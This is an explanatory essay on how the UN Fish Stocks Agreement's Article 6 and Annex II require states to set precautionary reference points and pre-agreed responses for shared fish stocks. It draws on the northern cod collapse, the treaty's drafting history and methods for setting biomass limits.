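# Precautionary reference points in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement: setting triggers for action in advance

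## Shared fish stocks and why managers acted too late

The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement is a 1995 treaty about fish that no country can manage alone. Straddling stocks live partly in national waters and partly on the high seas. Swan, in *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, a guide published by the UN, gives cod, halibut, pollock and squid as examples. Highly migratory stocks travel across whole oceans and include tuna, swordfish, marlin and many sharks. The treaty requires states that fish these stocks to decide in advance at what level of depletion or fishing pressure they will act, and what they will then do. Negotiations opened in April 1993, nine months after the collapse of the northern cod stock led Canada to close the fishery off Newfoundland, once among the largest in the world.

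Until the 1970s, most coastal states controlled only a narrow belt of sea, often twelve miles wide or less, and anyone could fish on the high seas beyond it. Grzybowski, Deitch and colleagues (1995) point out in *A Historical Perspective Leading Up to and Including the United Nations Conference* that nobody fishing there had a reason to conserve, since other boats could catch whatever they left. Coastal states then claimed zones of 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres), which the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea confirmed. A coastal state decides who may fish in its zone and how much they may catch, while the high seas beyond remain largely open to all. The Convention obliges states that fish the same stock on either side of the boundary to cooperate, but Grzybowski and colleagues note that it contains no guidance on how to do so and no remedy if they fail.

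States usually cooperate through a regional fisheries body, a treaty organisation through which they set catch limits for the shared stocks of one area. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) has done this since 1979 for waters beyond the 200-mile line off eastern Canada. Scientists first estimate how many fish are in each stock and report to the members. The members then meet to agree on a total allowable catch (TAC) for the coming period and divide it among themselves.

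### How scientists estimate a stock

Scientists cannot count cod directly, so they infer the biomass of a stock (its estimated weight, usually of the breeding adults) from what fishing removes. Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, gives a simple example. If fleets land 150,000 tonnes and scientists believe that this was 25 percent of the stock, the stock weighed 600,000 tonnes. If the true share was 15 percent, it weighed 1,000,000 tonnes. The two figures differ only because they assume different levels of fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish.

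Assessment scientists work backwards by age. They take the nine-year-old cod in this year's catch, add an allowance for natural deaths, and calculate how many of that brood must have been alive at eight, at seven and so on. The method works well for broods that have already passed through the fishery but is weakest for the fish still in the sea, which are the ones managers need to know about. For recent years, scientists therefore adjust the estimates to fit research vessel surveys and the commercial catch rate, which is the tonnes a fleet lands per unit of fishing effort. The catch rate tracks biomass only if a unit of effort always takes the same share of the stock. *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1995, describes this as the usual assumption.

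The errors are large even with modern methods. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning biomass of northern cod at 542,000 tonnes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 423,000 to 696,000 tonnes (roughly 22 percent below the estimate to 28 percent above it). That interval covers only the uncertainty included in the model. New data can also change the estimates for past years. In 2025, the department's lead scientist on the stock told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the model gave about 524,000 tonnes for January of that year, but the 2026 assessment gives 449,000 tonnes for 2025.

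A growth curve shows why such errors matter. An unfished stock sits near the most its waters can support, and births there roughly balance deaths. Thin it out and the survivors find more food, so the stock produces a yearly surplus that fleets can take without shrinking it. The simplest version, the Schaefer model, is

surplus = r × B × (1 − B/K),

where B is biomass, K is the unfished biomass and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. Take invented values of 1,000,000 tonnes for K and 0.4 for r. At 900,000 tonnes the surplus is 36,000 tonnes a year. It peaks at 100,000 tonnes when the stock is at 500,000, and at 100,000 tonnes of stock it is back to 36,000. The peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The biomass that supplies it, BMSY, is 500,000 tonnes, and the matching fishing mortality, FMSY, is 0.2, or a fifth of the stock each year in this simple model.

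Suppose managers believe the stock is 500,000 tonnes and allow a catch of 100,000, but the stock is actually 300,000. The surplus is only 84,000 tonnes, so the stock shrinks by 16,000 in the first year, a change too small for most surveys to detect. Because a smaller stock grows by less, the loss increases each year. If the catch stays the same, the stock halves within six years and is gone in the ninth.

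Real curves are harder to estimate than this one. FAO judged that estimates of the effort giving MSY would seldom be accurate to within 20 percent, and concluded that FMSY is better used as an upper limit than as a target. For northern cod, Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, found that BMSY shifted by about a million tonnes depending on which years were used to average the stock's biology.

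A target reference point is the level of biomass or fishing mortality that managers aim for on average. A limit reference point is a level they agree to have only a very low risk of crossing. A trigger point is a level, reached before the limit, at which the agreed response begins. A harvest control rule is a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate of the stock into a permitted catch or fishing effort.

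### Northern cod, 1977 to 1992

For a century before 1950, the northern cod stock yielded around 250,000 tonnes a year. Foreign trawlers then drove the catch up to 810,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 the catch had fallen to 138,000. Canada took control in 1977, when it declared its 200-mile zone, and set a cautious target for fishing mortality of about 0.20, which removes about 18 percent of the harvestable fish each year. The stock appeared to respond. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for Canada's Parliament, the total allowable catch rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in the mid-1980s, and a government task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Owners bought vessels and built processing plants based on that projection.

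The review panel that Harris chaired concluded in 1990 that true fishing mortality had been at least double the target rate since 1977. Much of the error in the assessments came from the catch rate. Canadian trawler crews were new to the offshore grounds, and between roughly 1980 and 1985 they became much better at finding and catching cod. Assessors read the rising catch rate as a sign that the stock was growing. When the panel recalculated fishing mortality for 1988 using only commercial catch rates, it got 0.34 from the full series starting in 1978 and 0.45 from just the most recent years. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018) describe the same problem in a herring fishery, where catch rates also rose as the fish declined. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* questions this explanation for the cod, treating it as a lesson that nobody had properly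 checked against the data, and re-estimates the stock to test it.

There were warnings well before the collapse. Inshore fishermen, whose catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, blamed the offshore trawlers. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, by Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, describes the response to George Winters, a government scientist who argued in 1986 that assessments had overstated the stock since 1977. The department's scientific advisory committee largely agreed, finding that catches at the target rate should have been 30 to 70 percent lower than those it had recommended. But it called the level of uncertainty "not unusual" and restated its forecast of growth. That autumn's research survey produced an extraordinarily high result, and the pressure to investigate further eased. Hutchings and colleagues argue that the stock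 could not possibly have grown so much in one year. The Harris panel later attributed the result to a probable change in the survey's timing.

By January 1989, two more years of data and a better model had brought the scientists to agreement, and they advised that fishing at the target rate now meant a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister appointed the Harris panel and set the catch at 235,000 tonnes, which the government said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". A year later the panel estimated fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher, a rate that removes roughly a third of the harvestable fish each year, and urged an immediate cut to 0.30 and then to 0.20. The minister accepted the report's principles but refused a further cut for 1990 because of the "additional hardships" it would cause.

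The decision for 1991 went wrong earlier, in the scientific advice. The scientific committee calculated that fishing at the target rate meant a catch of 100,000 tonnes, but advised that the target need not be reached that year. The committee of officials and industry representatives that advised the minister therefore never considered 100,000 tonnes. Hutchings and colleagues report that this committee debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, with little information about the risk of each, and that the minister chose 190,000.

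The table compares the catch implied by Canada's own target with what followed. The figures come from Emery, except those for the 1991 target, which come from Hutchings and colleagues.

| Year | Catch at the target rate (tonnes) | TAC (tonnes) | Reported catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1991 | 100,000 | 190,000 | 150,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000 (June estimate) | 120,000 (from February) | Fishery closed 2 July |

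The low catch in 1991 was not restraint. Inshore boats landed only about half their allowance.

In June 1992 the scientific council of NAFO (1992) found the stock at or near its lowest recorded level. Estimates of the spawning biomass ranged from 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million thirty years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a moratorium.

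The cause of the steep final drop is still disputed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) attributed the decline "primarily to ecological factors", citing unusually cold water, although the department's scientific committee had named no main cause. Hutchings and colleagues cite published studies that blame overfishing. *Why do fish stocks collapse?* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, 1997) adds evidence from six Canadian cod stocks consistent with crews discarding young fish that never appeared in the catch records. The current assessment model estimates a severe spike in natural mortality around 1992 to 1994, which complicates the case that fishing alone caused the drop. If that estimate is right, a catch of 125,000 tonnes in 1989 might not have prevented a collapse, but it would still have left more adult cod in the water when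 conditions worsened.

The Canadian government expected the northern cod closure to last two years. For the stock to recover that quickly, its spawning population would have had to more than double each year, but published estimates implied annual growth of 9 to 19 percent. Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024. Owens, in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, reports that 30,000 people lost their work.

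### Why delay kept winning

Two things went wrong, and they need different remedies. Before 1989 the main problem was the estimates, so even a minister who followed the scientific advice exactly would have allowed far too much fishing. From 1989 the scientists had the direction right, but the response fell short. Canada had a target but had not set a biomass level that would trigger a specified cut. Regular explains that the limit Canada adopted in 2010 was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. By that measure, the stock was around its limit in the decade when the TAC rose to 266,000 tonnes.

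Without a binding rule, the catch was renegotiated every year. One of the options for 1991 came from a rule of thumb that already made cuts smaller by moving the TAC only halfway from its current level to the target catch. Applied to the 1989 advice, this rule would have given a TAC of about 196,000 tonnes. In both years, the minister set the TAC above the halfway figure.

The people who stood to lose from a cut knew who they were and roughly how much they would lose. The fishery supported some 31,000 jobs, directly and indirectly, in 1991. The gains would have come years later, since these cod spawn at around seven years old, and would have gone partly to people not yet fishing. Earlier optimism made cuts harder. The Harris panel observed that every licence, plant and boat loan creates a claim on fish to pay for it. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and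 Maguire, 1996) also lists overcapacity built on optimistic long-term forecasts as one way assessment errors lead to overfishing.

Uncertainty about the data also delayed action. In 1987, independent reviewers found that the data fitted a twofold range of fishing mortality, so there was scientific support for both a given quota and one half its size. When negotiators set next year's catch, they know a cut will cause losses but can dispute the danger to the stock, so those with the most to lose can reasonably ask for another year of data. Forecasts also remained reassuring until very late. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a stock summary written shortly before the closure, forecast further growth at catches of around 200,000 tonnes.

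Sharing a stock gives managers another excuse to delay. On average only 3 to 5 percent of northern cod were outside Canada's zone, yet Canada estimated that foreign fleets caught 48,900 tonnes outside it in 1991. The European Community argued that a ban outside the zone made no sense while Canadians fished inside it. Many Canadians blamed the foreign fleets.

The case for deciding early rests on this record. While a stock is healthy, states can negotiate a rule without putting anyone's next season at stake. FAO concluded that the grounds for action should above all be "clear and indisputable", even if that makes them less precise, so that managers can act without negotiating again. Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, compare managers who adopt such a rule to Odysseus tied to the mast. But they also found that the rules they examined in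 six cases all had provisions that loosened the link between the stock estimate and the catch, and that governments have rewritten rules in a crisis.

An error in the stock estimate also leads to an error in the catch limit that a rule sets. A rule that tied the catch to Canada's target would have forced managers to cut the TAC to 125,000 tonnes in 1989. In 1987, the same rule would have allowed overfishing to continue because the assessment included the inflated survey, unless the rule had a margin for an error of that size.

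## What Article 6 and Annex II require, and how they were agreed

Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement requires states to set reference points and responses in advance, and Annex II gives guidelines for choosing and using the points. Delegates negotiated both in New York between 1993 and 1995. An early draft would have made the response automatic, and it is debatable how much of that idea survived in the adopted text.

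### Drafting the text, 1993 to 1995

The UN General Assembly called the conference after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, and delegates elected Satya Nandan, a Fijian diplomat, to chair it. Nandan avoided votes and sought consensus on every article, so a determined group could hold up any clause.

FAO's *Conference Sessions*, a history of the talks, describes two camps. Coastal states mostly wanted a binding treaty. Distant-water states, whose fleets fished far from home, preferred a declaration or a General Assembly resolution. This second camp included China, Japan, Korea, Poland and the European Community. Coastal states also wanted to limit the rules to the high seas, while distant-water states wanted them to cover each stock throughout its range, including inside the 200-mile zones.

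In July 1993 Argentina, Canada, Chile, Iceland and New Zealand tabled a complete draft treaty, the *Draft Convention on the Conservation and Management of Straddling Fish Stocks* (United Nations 1993). An annex called for "precautionary management thresholds". When a stock reached a threshold, a response that states had already chosen would follow "automatically", so they would lose no time deciding what to do. The annex also called for a threshold total allowable catch (TAC), below which a moratorium would apply automatically. If catches, catch rates or fish sizes declined over time, states would have to cut the TAC and end any fishing subsidies. The inshore catch of northern cod fell by more than a third between 1982 and 1986, so this last provision might have applied even while trawler catch rates were rising.

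Two limits weakened the automatic thresholds. The body of the draft required only "appropriate precautionary measures, such as those" in the annex, so a state could have chosen other measures. The draft also applied only to the high seas, so an automatic moratorium would have stopped foreign trawlers outside the 200-mile line but left the coastal state free to keep fishing the same stock inside it. FAO records that some delegations on both sides thought the draft was premature, and that the draft had little lasting effect on the talks.

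At the end of that session the conference asked FAO for two papers, which FAO supplied in early 1994. One dealt with the precautionary approach. Distant-water states had argued that precaution came from pollution control and did not transfer to fishing, and they feared that it would encourage moratoria. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–31 March 1994* (1994), FAO replied that managers should give the stock the benefit of the doubt and agree on minimum standards and critical thresholds. FAO also accepted that fishing cannot feed people without having some effect on stocks and ecosystems. The other paper, FAO's *Reference points for fisheries management* (1994), dealt with MSY. Presenting it, FAO's representative told delegates that knowledge of fish populations and of the fishing economy was too imperfect for MSY to be an efficient or safe target.

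Nandan set up two working groups in March 1994 to develop the papers further. The first, under Andrés Couve of Chile, dealt with the precautionary approach and soon divided over moratoria. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one distant-water state feared precaution could become simply a means of declaring a moratorium. A coastal state offered to call it a zero quota instead. The next day a distant-water state said it could accept thresholds if they were not mandatory, and wanted states to set them case by case and species by species. Couve suggested using the annex of the five-state draft as technical guidelines, but the Bulletin quotes a delegate who thought it "out of kilter" to write guidelines before agreeing on the substance. Seven states worked late into the night on a compromise, but Couve sent the result to the full conference as a proposal rather than a consensus.

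### The scientists' working group

The second group, made up of scientists and technical staff under Andrew Rosenberg of the United States, worked on reference points and moved faster than the first. Rosenberg asked members in his outline to separate the targets that managers aim for from the limits that protect the stock, and to deal with uncertainty in the estimates. Six delegations and two non-governmental organisations sent in text, and the group had a six-page draft on its second day. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account shows broad agreement on nearly all of the draft, but also three arguments that shaped the final annex.

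Delegates disagreed about what to do with MSY. The Law of the Sea Convention obliges states to keep stocks at levels that can produce it, and a speaker in Couve's group had called it the "holy cow" of fisheries management. In Rosenberg's group, one delegate proposed keeping MSY as a philosophical reference point but not a mathematical one. Nandan told members to treat MSY as the Convention defines it, which ruled out discarding it. FAO's representative had already told Couve's group that MSY might become a minimum standard for rebuilding depleted stocks. The adopted annex takes a similar approach, with FMSY as a ceiling on fishing and BMSY as a possible goal for rebuilding.

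The history of MSY also made delegates wary of fixing any other reference point in a treaty. MSY was the accepted science when it was written into the Convention, and it stayed there after scientists lost confidence in it. The group wanted reference points that managers could update as data and methods improved, so Annex II contains no tonnages or percentages. It describes the kinds of reference point that states need and leaves states to set the values, usually through regional fisheries bodies. This prevents a mistaken value from staying in the treaty for decades, but each body has to negotiate its own limits and has none if its members cannot agree.

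The group could not agree on the paragraph about the biological unity of stocks. It treated a stock as one population wherever it swims, so managers would have to consider its entire range. Distant-water states would not compromise on this principle. Chile refused to accept it and sought stronger rights for coastal states over straddling stocks. Coastal states in general did not dispute the biology, but they feared that managing a stock as a unit would give others a say over their own waters. The group sent its text to Nandan and noted the disagreement.

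Biological unity matters for any trigger because a stock has only one biomass. If a coastal state and the fleets outside its zone use different limits, they can disagree about whether the stock has crossed the limit. Annex II does not mention biological unity, but Article 7 requires states to take it into account when they make their measures inside and outside national zones compatible. Article 3 extends Article 6 to national waters. The distant-water states therefore largely got what they wanted on where the precautionary rules apply.

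### From working paper to annex

The United Nations' *UNFSA Procedural History* dates Rosenberg's report to 24 March 1994. Six days later, Nandan issued a revised negotiating text that reduced the guidelines to five paragraphs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin called them "watered-down" and complained that they blurred the distinction between targets and limits. The new text also left out moratoria, as the distant-water states wanted, but it required states to begin recovery plans "immediately" if a stock crossed a reference point.

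The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that when delegates returned to the guidelines in August 1994, India, Indonesia and Nandan himself admitted that they did not fully understand some of the provisions. Nandan then produced the first draft written as a binding agreement. Its annex was longer but was still titled "Suggested Guidelines", and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin objected that the annex only suggested that states might introduce reference points.

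The status of the annex was the main issue when talks resumed in March 1995, the month Canada seized a Spanish trawler just outside its zone. The United States argued that Article 6 would not work unless the annex was mandatory. Sri Lanka replied that mandatory reference points would be a considerable burden on developing countries, and Papua New Guinea and the Philippines said that such countries would need technical help to carry out some of the measures. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 March* (1995) also records that the European Union tried to delete the word "precautionary" before "reference points". New Zealand called this an unacceptable change of substance, and the word stayed.

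Until the last session, delegates disagreed over whether states should "observe" or "apply" the guidelines in the annex. A draft that the United Nations (1995) circulated on 19 July, supposedly to tidy the language, used "observe". The United States, the European Union, Norway and Russia wanted "apply", which they considered stricter, and the adopted text uses it. The word "suggested" had also been removed from the annex's title. Delegates adopted the Agreement on 4 August 1995, and it entered into force on 11 December 2001.

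### What Article 6 requires

In treaty drafting, "shall" creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. Article 6 uses "shall" in every paragraph and never uses "should".

Article 6(2) requires states to be more cautious when information is "uncertain, unreliable or inadequate", and forbids them to use the absence of adequate science as a reason to postpone measures or not take them. This is broader than the 1992 Rio Declaration, which applies only where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The five-state draft had copied that condition, and a distant-water state in Couve's group had asked for the exact Rio wording. Article 6(2) leaves the condition out, so states do not have to show that a stock is in serious danger before they act on poor data.

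Article 6(2) lets fishing continue and does not reverse the burden of proof. Some versions of the precautionary approach do, forbidding an activity until its supporters prove it safe, as NASCO (1997), the regional body for North Atlantic salmon, noted in a paper on its own policy. Article 6(2) also does not specify how much more cautious states must be. Had it applied in 1987, when the northern cod data supported both a given quota and one half its size, managers could not have used the need for better data as a reason to do nothing. It would have favoured the smaller quota without strictly requiring it.

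Article 6(3)(b) requires states to apply the guidelines in Annex II and, using the best science they have, to set reference points for each stock and determine "the action to be taken if they are exceeded". A reference point is "exceeded" when fishing mortality rises above it or biomass falls below it. The duty to determine the action is more important than the duty to set the points. Canada had a target for northern cod in the 1980s but no agreed response for when fishing exceeded it, and a state in the same position today would not comply with this clause.

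The clause sets no date by which states must choose their reference points and does not say how strong the action must be. Article 6(3)(c) also requires states to take into account socio-economic conditions and uncertainty about the size and productivity of the stock. A minister worried about "additional hardships" could cite the socio-economic requirement when choosing the action. That argument would be weaker once the stock had crossed the reference point, because the next paragraph makes no exception for hardship.

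Article 6(4) requires states to take measures, as a stock or fishery approaches a reference point, to ensure that it does not cross it. If it does, they must "without delay" take the action they determined under Article 6(3)(b) to restore the stock. The first duty is the legal basis for setting a trigger point ahead of the limit. The second also sets some minimum requirement for the planned action, because its purpose must be to restore the stock, and a promise merely to hold a meeting would be unlikely to do that.

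The paragraph does not specify who decides that a stock has crossed the reference point. In July 1995, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Malaysia told delegates that the text was unclear about who would have the final judgment and suggested naming the regional bodies. The adopted text still refers only to "States". Members that want to delay action can therefore contest the stock estimate before discussing how to respond.

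Article 6(5) requires states to monitor a stock more closely when its status is of concern, and to revise their measures regularly as new information arrives. That information can justify loosening a measure as well as tightening it. Article 6(6) requires cautious catch and effort limits for new fisheries, and Article 6(7) covers emergencies.

Article 6(7) deals with emergencies, and negotiators widened its scope late in the talks. In April 1995 Peru proposed interim measures for events such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. The European Union, Japan, Korea and Malta rejected the proposal, and China asked who would judge what counted as an emergency. The draft of 19 July covered only natural phenomena. Peru and Uruguay then asked for a paragraph on stocks in danger for other reasons, such as overfishing, and the adopted text includes a version of it. States must adopt temporary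 emergency measures when a natural event harms a stock or when fishing seriously threatens it. This duty does not depend on any reference point, so it still applies when states have failed to set one.

### What Annex II adds

The seven paragraphs of Annex II mix duties with recommendations. The table separates them.

| Paragraph | Content | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines a precautionary reference point as an estimated value from an agreed scientific procedure | "can" be used as a guide |
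| 2 | Use both limit and target reference points | should |
| 3 | Fit the points to the individual stock, its fishery and the main uncertainties | should |
| 4 | Keep stocks at, or restore them to, levels consistent with the agreed points | shall |
| 4 | Use the points to trigger pre-agreed action, and have measures ready for when a stock approaches one | shall |
| 5 | Keep the risk of crossing a limit very low | shall |
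| 5 | Begin action for recovery if a stock is below a limit or at risk of falling below it | should |
| 5 | Ensure that targets are not exceeded on average | shall |
| 6 | Set provisional reference points when information is poor or absent, and monitor the fishery more closely | shall |
| 6 | Base provisional points on similar, better-known stocks | may |
| 7 | Regard FMSY as a minimum standard for limit reference points | should |
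| 7 | For stocks that are not overfished, keep fishing mortality from exceeding FMSY and biomass from falling below a threshold set in advance | shall |
| 7 | For overfished stocks, use BMSY as a rebuilding target | can |

Paragraph 4 of Annex II comes closest to the five-state draft. Under it, reference points "shall be used to trigger pre-agreed conservation and management action". It keeps the draft's idea of agreeing on the response in advance but omits the word "automatically".

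Under paragraph 5 of Annex II, a fishery may exceed its target in some years but not on average, while the risk of crossing a limit must be "very low". The annex gives no figure for "very low", so one regional body could choose a 5 percent chance and another 20 percent, and both could claim to comply. The annex also doesn't specify the period over which to measure the risk. If years are independent, a 5 percent chance each year means about a 40 percent chance of crossing the limit at least once in ten years.

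Together with paragraph 7, this standard changes the role of MSY. "Minimum standard" means that a limit on fishing mortality should be no higher than FMSY, but it may be lower. In the earlier simple model of a stock of invented size, FMSY was 0.2. Managers who aim at 0.2 and sometimes miss in each direction will overfish in roughly half of all years. If 0.2 is instead a limit, and the risk of crossing it must be very low, they have to aim below it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin considered this a significant step forward in its summary of the annex. It was a large change from the Convention, under which MSY had been the goal.

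Paragraph 7 is firmer about healthy stocks than about overfished ones, although overfished stocks need action more. If a stock is not overfished, states "shall" keep fishing mortality from exceeding FMSY. For an overfished stock, the paragraph has only the general "should" on limits and a statement that BMSY "can" serve as a rebuilding target. Paragraph 5 also uses "should" for recovery action. Article 6(4) largely makes up for this by requiring states to act without delay, but only if they have already determined an action. If they have not, they are in breach of Article 6(3)(b), but on a strict reading Article 6(4) has no agreed action to enforce.

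How much the word "should" weakens Annex II is debatable. The annex is an integral part of the treaty and Article 6(3)(b) obliges states to apply it, so a state cannot simply ignore its recommendations. But a duty to apply a recommendation is weaker than a duty to obey an order. Malta likewise warned in April 1995 that "should" could make the annex on data collection look optional. The most defensible reading is that a state may depart from a "should" in Annex II only if it can justify doing so, for example with evidence about the particular stock.

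### Whether the response is automatic

States have a legal duty to act once a stock crosses its limit, with no further vote needed, but the catch limit stays the same until states decide to change it. The treaty's response can seem fully automatic because Annex II uses the word "trigger" and Article 6(4) uses the phrase "without delay".

Suppose the members of a regional body have agreed to halve a TAC of 60,000 tonnes if a stock's biomass falls below 200,000 tonnes, and their scientists then report 180,000 tonnes. The Fish Stocks Agreement does not automatically lower the TAC to 30,000 tonnes. The members first have to accept the estimate, then adopt the lower TAC under the body's voting rules, which may let a member object and exempt itself. Finally, each government has to apply the cut to its vessels. Any of these steps can be delayed, and until they are all complete, the vessels may still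 fish against the old TAC.

A regional body can remove one of the steps by adopting a harvest control rule. The treaty allows this and arguably encourages it, but does not require it. The drafting history supports reading the treaty as not requiring such a rule. The 1993 draft used the word "automatically" for both thresholds and moratoria, but distant-water states resisted mandatory thresholds in Couve's group. The word does not appear in the text that everyone accepted.

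The duty would have discouraged delay over northern cod without making it impossible. If the treaty had bound Canada in 1989, and its agreed action under Article 6(3)(b) had been an immediate return to the target rate of fishing, the minister could still have set the TAC at 235,000 tonnes instead of 125,000. But he would have been breaking a treaty as well as rejecting advice, and other governments would have had legal grounds to complain.

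### What a court could add

The Agreement has a compulsory procedure for settling disputes. If negotiation fails, one party can take another to a court or tribunal without its consent to the particular case. The forum may be the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the International Court of Justice or a panel of arbitrators. The procedure applies even to states that have not joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and it also covers disputes under regional fisheries agreements (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24 July*, 1995). Parties can also refer a technical disagreement, for instance over a stock estimate, to an expert panel that cannot bind them.

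Under Article 6, judges could readily establish whether a state had helped to determine a limit for a stock and the action to take if it was exceeded, and whether the state had then taken that action. They would find it harder to rule on whether a risk was "very low" or a measure cautious enough. Their most useful power may be to order provisional measures, such as a temporary catch limit, which could protect a stock long before a final judgment.

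The procedure has a large exception for coastal states. Article 32 adopts a rule from the Convention that a coastal state need not accept binding settlement of disputes about its rights over fish in its own zone, including how it sets the allowable catch there. Article 6 applies inside the zone, but another state generally cannot force the coastal state to go before a judge over that catch. For northern cod, with 95 percent or more of the stock inside Canada's zone, a foreign government could not have used the procedure to force Canada to lower its quota.

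No state appears to have used compulsory dispute settlement to enforce Article 6. The claimant would have to sue a government with which it negotiates quotas every year, and if a regional body as a whole had failed to act, the claimant would often share the blame.

The nearest precedent is a case under the Law of the Sea Convention, brought before the Fish Stocks Agreement was in force. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand challenged Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but still ordered all three countries to keep their catches to the last allocations they had agreed. A year later a separate panel of arbitrators revoked the order. It found that it had no jurisdiction, because the three countries' own tuna treaty required every party's consent to a binding ruling.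 The arbitrators added that the Fish Stocks Agreement, once in force, should go far towards resolving such procedural problems for the states that joined it.

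## Setting the limit and its safety margin

Annex II requires a limit for every shared stock but leaves the number to scientists. In the Northeast Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) does this work. ICES is a scientific body that advises governments but does not set catches. NAFO has its own scientific council. The scientists first decide where the limit lies, then add a margin because their estimate of the stock may be wrong.

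### Placing the limit

A biomass limit is meant to mark the point where a stock begins to lose its ability to replace itself. When spawners are plentiful, adding more makes little difference to recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year, but below some level recruitment falls as spawners decline. To find that level, scientists plot each year's recruitment against the spawning biomass that produced it and fit a "hockey stick" line, which climbs from zero and then runs flat. They set the limit at the biomass where the line bends.

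This method ties the limit to the harm that managers want to avoid, but it needs records of the stock at both high and low levels, and a clear bend between them. Lordan, Orio and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF2)*, describe how often the data are inadequate. For herring west of Scotland, three ways of reading the same plot put the limit at 46,600, 107,000 and 430,770 tonnes. For western horse mackerel, the fitted line depends heavily on a single year, 1982. In about a third of the stocks they discuss, recruitment keeps rising with biomass across the whole record, so the data show no flat part.

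Where the plot shows no pattern, ICES has often set the limit at the lowest biomass on record, reasoning that recruitment did not visibly fail there. Lordan and colleagues report that 32 of 79 stocks had limits of this kind, and another 10 had limits derived from the lowest biomass. Such a limit reflects the history of fishing more than the biology of the fish. A heavily fished stock gets a low limit, which could encourage further depletion, while a lightly fished stock gets a high one. ICES's *Working Group on Precautionary Approach Terminology* (2001) warned that a high limit of this kind could prevent managers from taking the largest sustainable catch. It also noted that ICES advice used the same label for a biomass where recruitment was known to be poor and for one below which the effects were unknown.

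Another approach is to set the limit at a fraction of the unfished biomass, commonly 20 percent. Scientists can then set a limit without waiting for recruitment to fail, and can use the same rule for many stocks. There is some biological support for a figure near 20 percent. A stock normally grows faster per fish as it shrinks, but in some badly depleted stocks this effect weakens or reverses (an Allee effect), and recovery becomes uncertain. In cod off southern Newfoundland, the Allee effect began at 44 to 46 percent of the largest spawning biomass on record. If that record biomass was about half the unfished level, the threshold was around 20 to 25 percent of the unfished level. The one-half figure is a guess, because people have probably fished these cod since the late 1400s.

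Scientists have plausible estimates of unfished biomass in New Zealand, where many fisheries are young, but not for North Sea cod. The fraction used to set the limit is also open to doubt. Lordan and colleagues report that at a fifth of the largest recorded spawning biomass, only 32 percent of North Atlantic stocks produced three quarters of their maximum recruitment. Limits set as a fraction of the largest recorded biomass showed no correlation with limits taken from the hockey-stick bend.

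The remaining option is to set the limit at a fraction of BMSY. Scientists usually know more about stocks fished at around FMSY than about unfished ones. Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management*, also give a theoretical argument for half of BMSY. They imagine managers who know that their model of the stock is wrong by up to a fixed amount, and who choose the rule that performs best under the worst error in that range. Such managers stop fishing at a higher biomass than managers who trust the model. With the error bound the paper assumes, they stop at half of BMSY. The model has only two age groups and one source of uncertainty, so it supports the convention of using half of BMSY but doesn't establish the right figure for any real stock. BMSY can also be hard to estimate, as it was for northern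 cod.

The table applies several conventions to the invented stock used earlier, which has an unfished biomass of 1,000,000 tonnes and a BMSY of 500,000 tonnes. The national rules come from Da-Rocha and colleagues, and the Northwest Atlantic rule from NAFO (2024).

| Convention | Limit (tonnes) | Response below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand "hard limit": a quarter of BMSY or 10% of unfished biomass, whichever is higher | 125,000 | Stop all fishing on the stock |
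| NAFO default: 30% of BMSY | 150,000 | Keep fishing mortality as low as possible |
| Australia: 20% of unfished biomass | 200,000 | Stop targeted fishing; some accidental catch may continue |
| New Zealand "soft limit": half of BMSY or 20% of unfished biomass, whichever is higher | 250,000 | Start a rebuilding plan with a deadline |
| United States: usually about half of BMSY | 250,000 | Start a rebuilding plan with a deadline |

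The highest limit is twice the lowest for the same stock. Some of the difference makes sense, because a government can reasonably require a plan earlier than it would close a fishery. The rest is a matter of judgement. FAO called decisions on limits and acceptable risk "inevitably arbitrary" but thought it essential that managers make them.

To narrow the choice, Canadian government scientists Marentette, Barrett and colleagues (2022) list four principles in *Proceedings of the Limit Reference Points and the Fish Stocks Provisions*: a limit should help avoid serious harm, rest on the best available information, be useful in practice and be possible to estimate reliably. These can conflict, since the hockey-stick bend is closest to serious harm but is often the hardest to estimate. Canada's Fisheries Act requires the minister to make a rebuilding plan when a major stock listed in regulations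 falls to its limit, so the choice of method can determine whether a plan is required.

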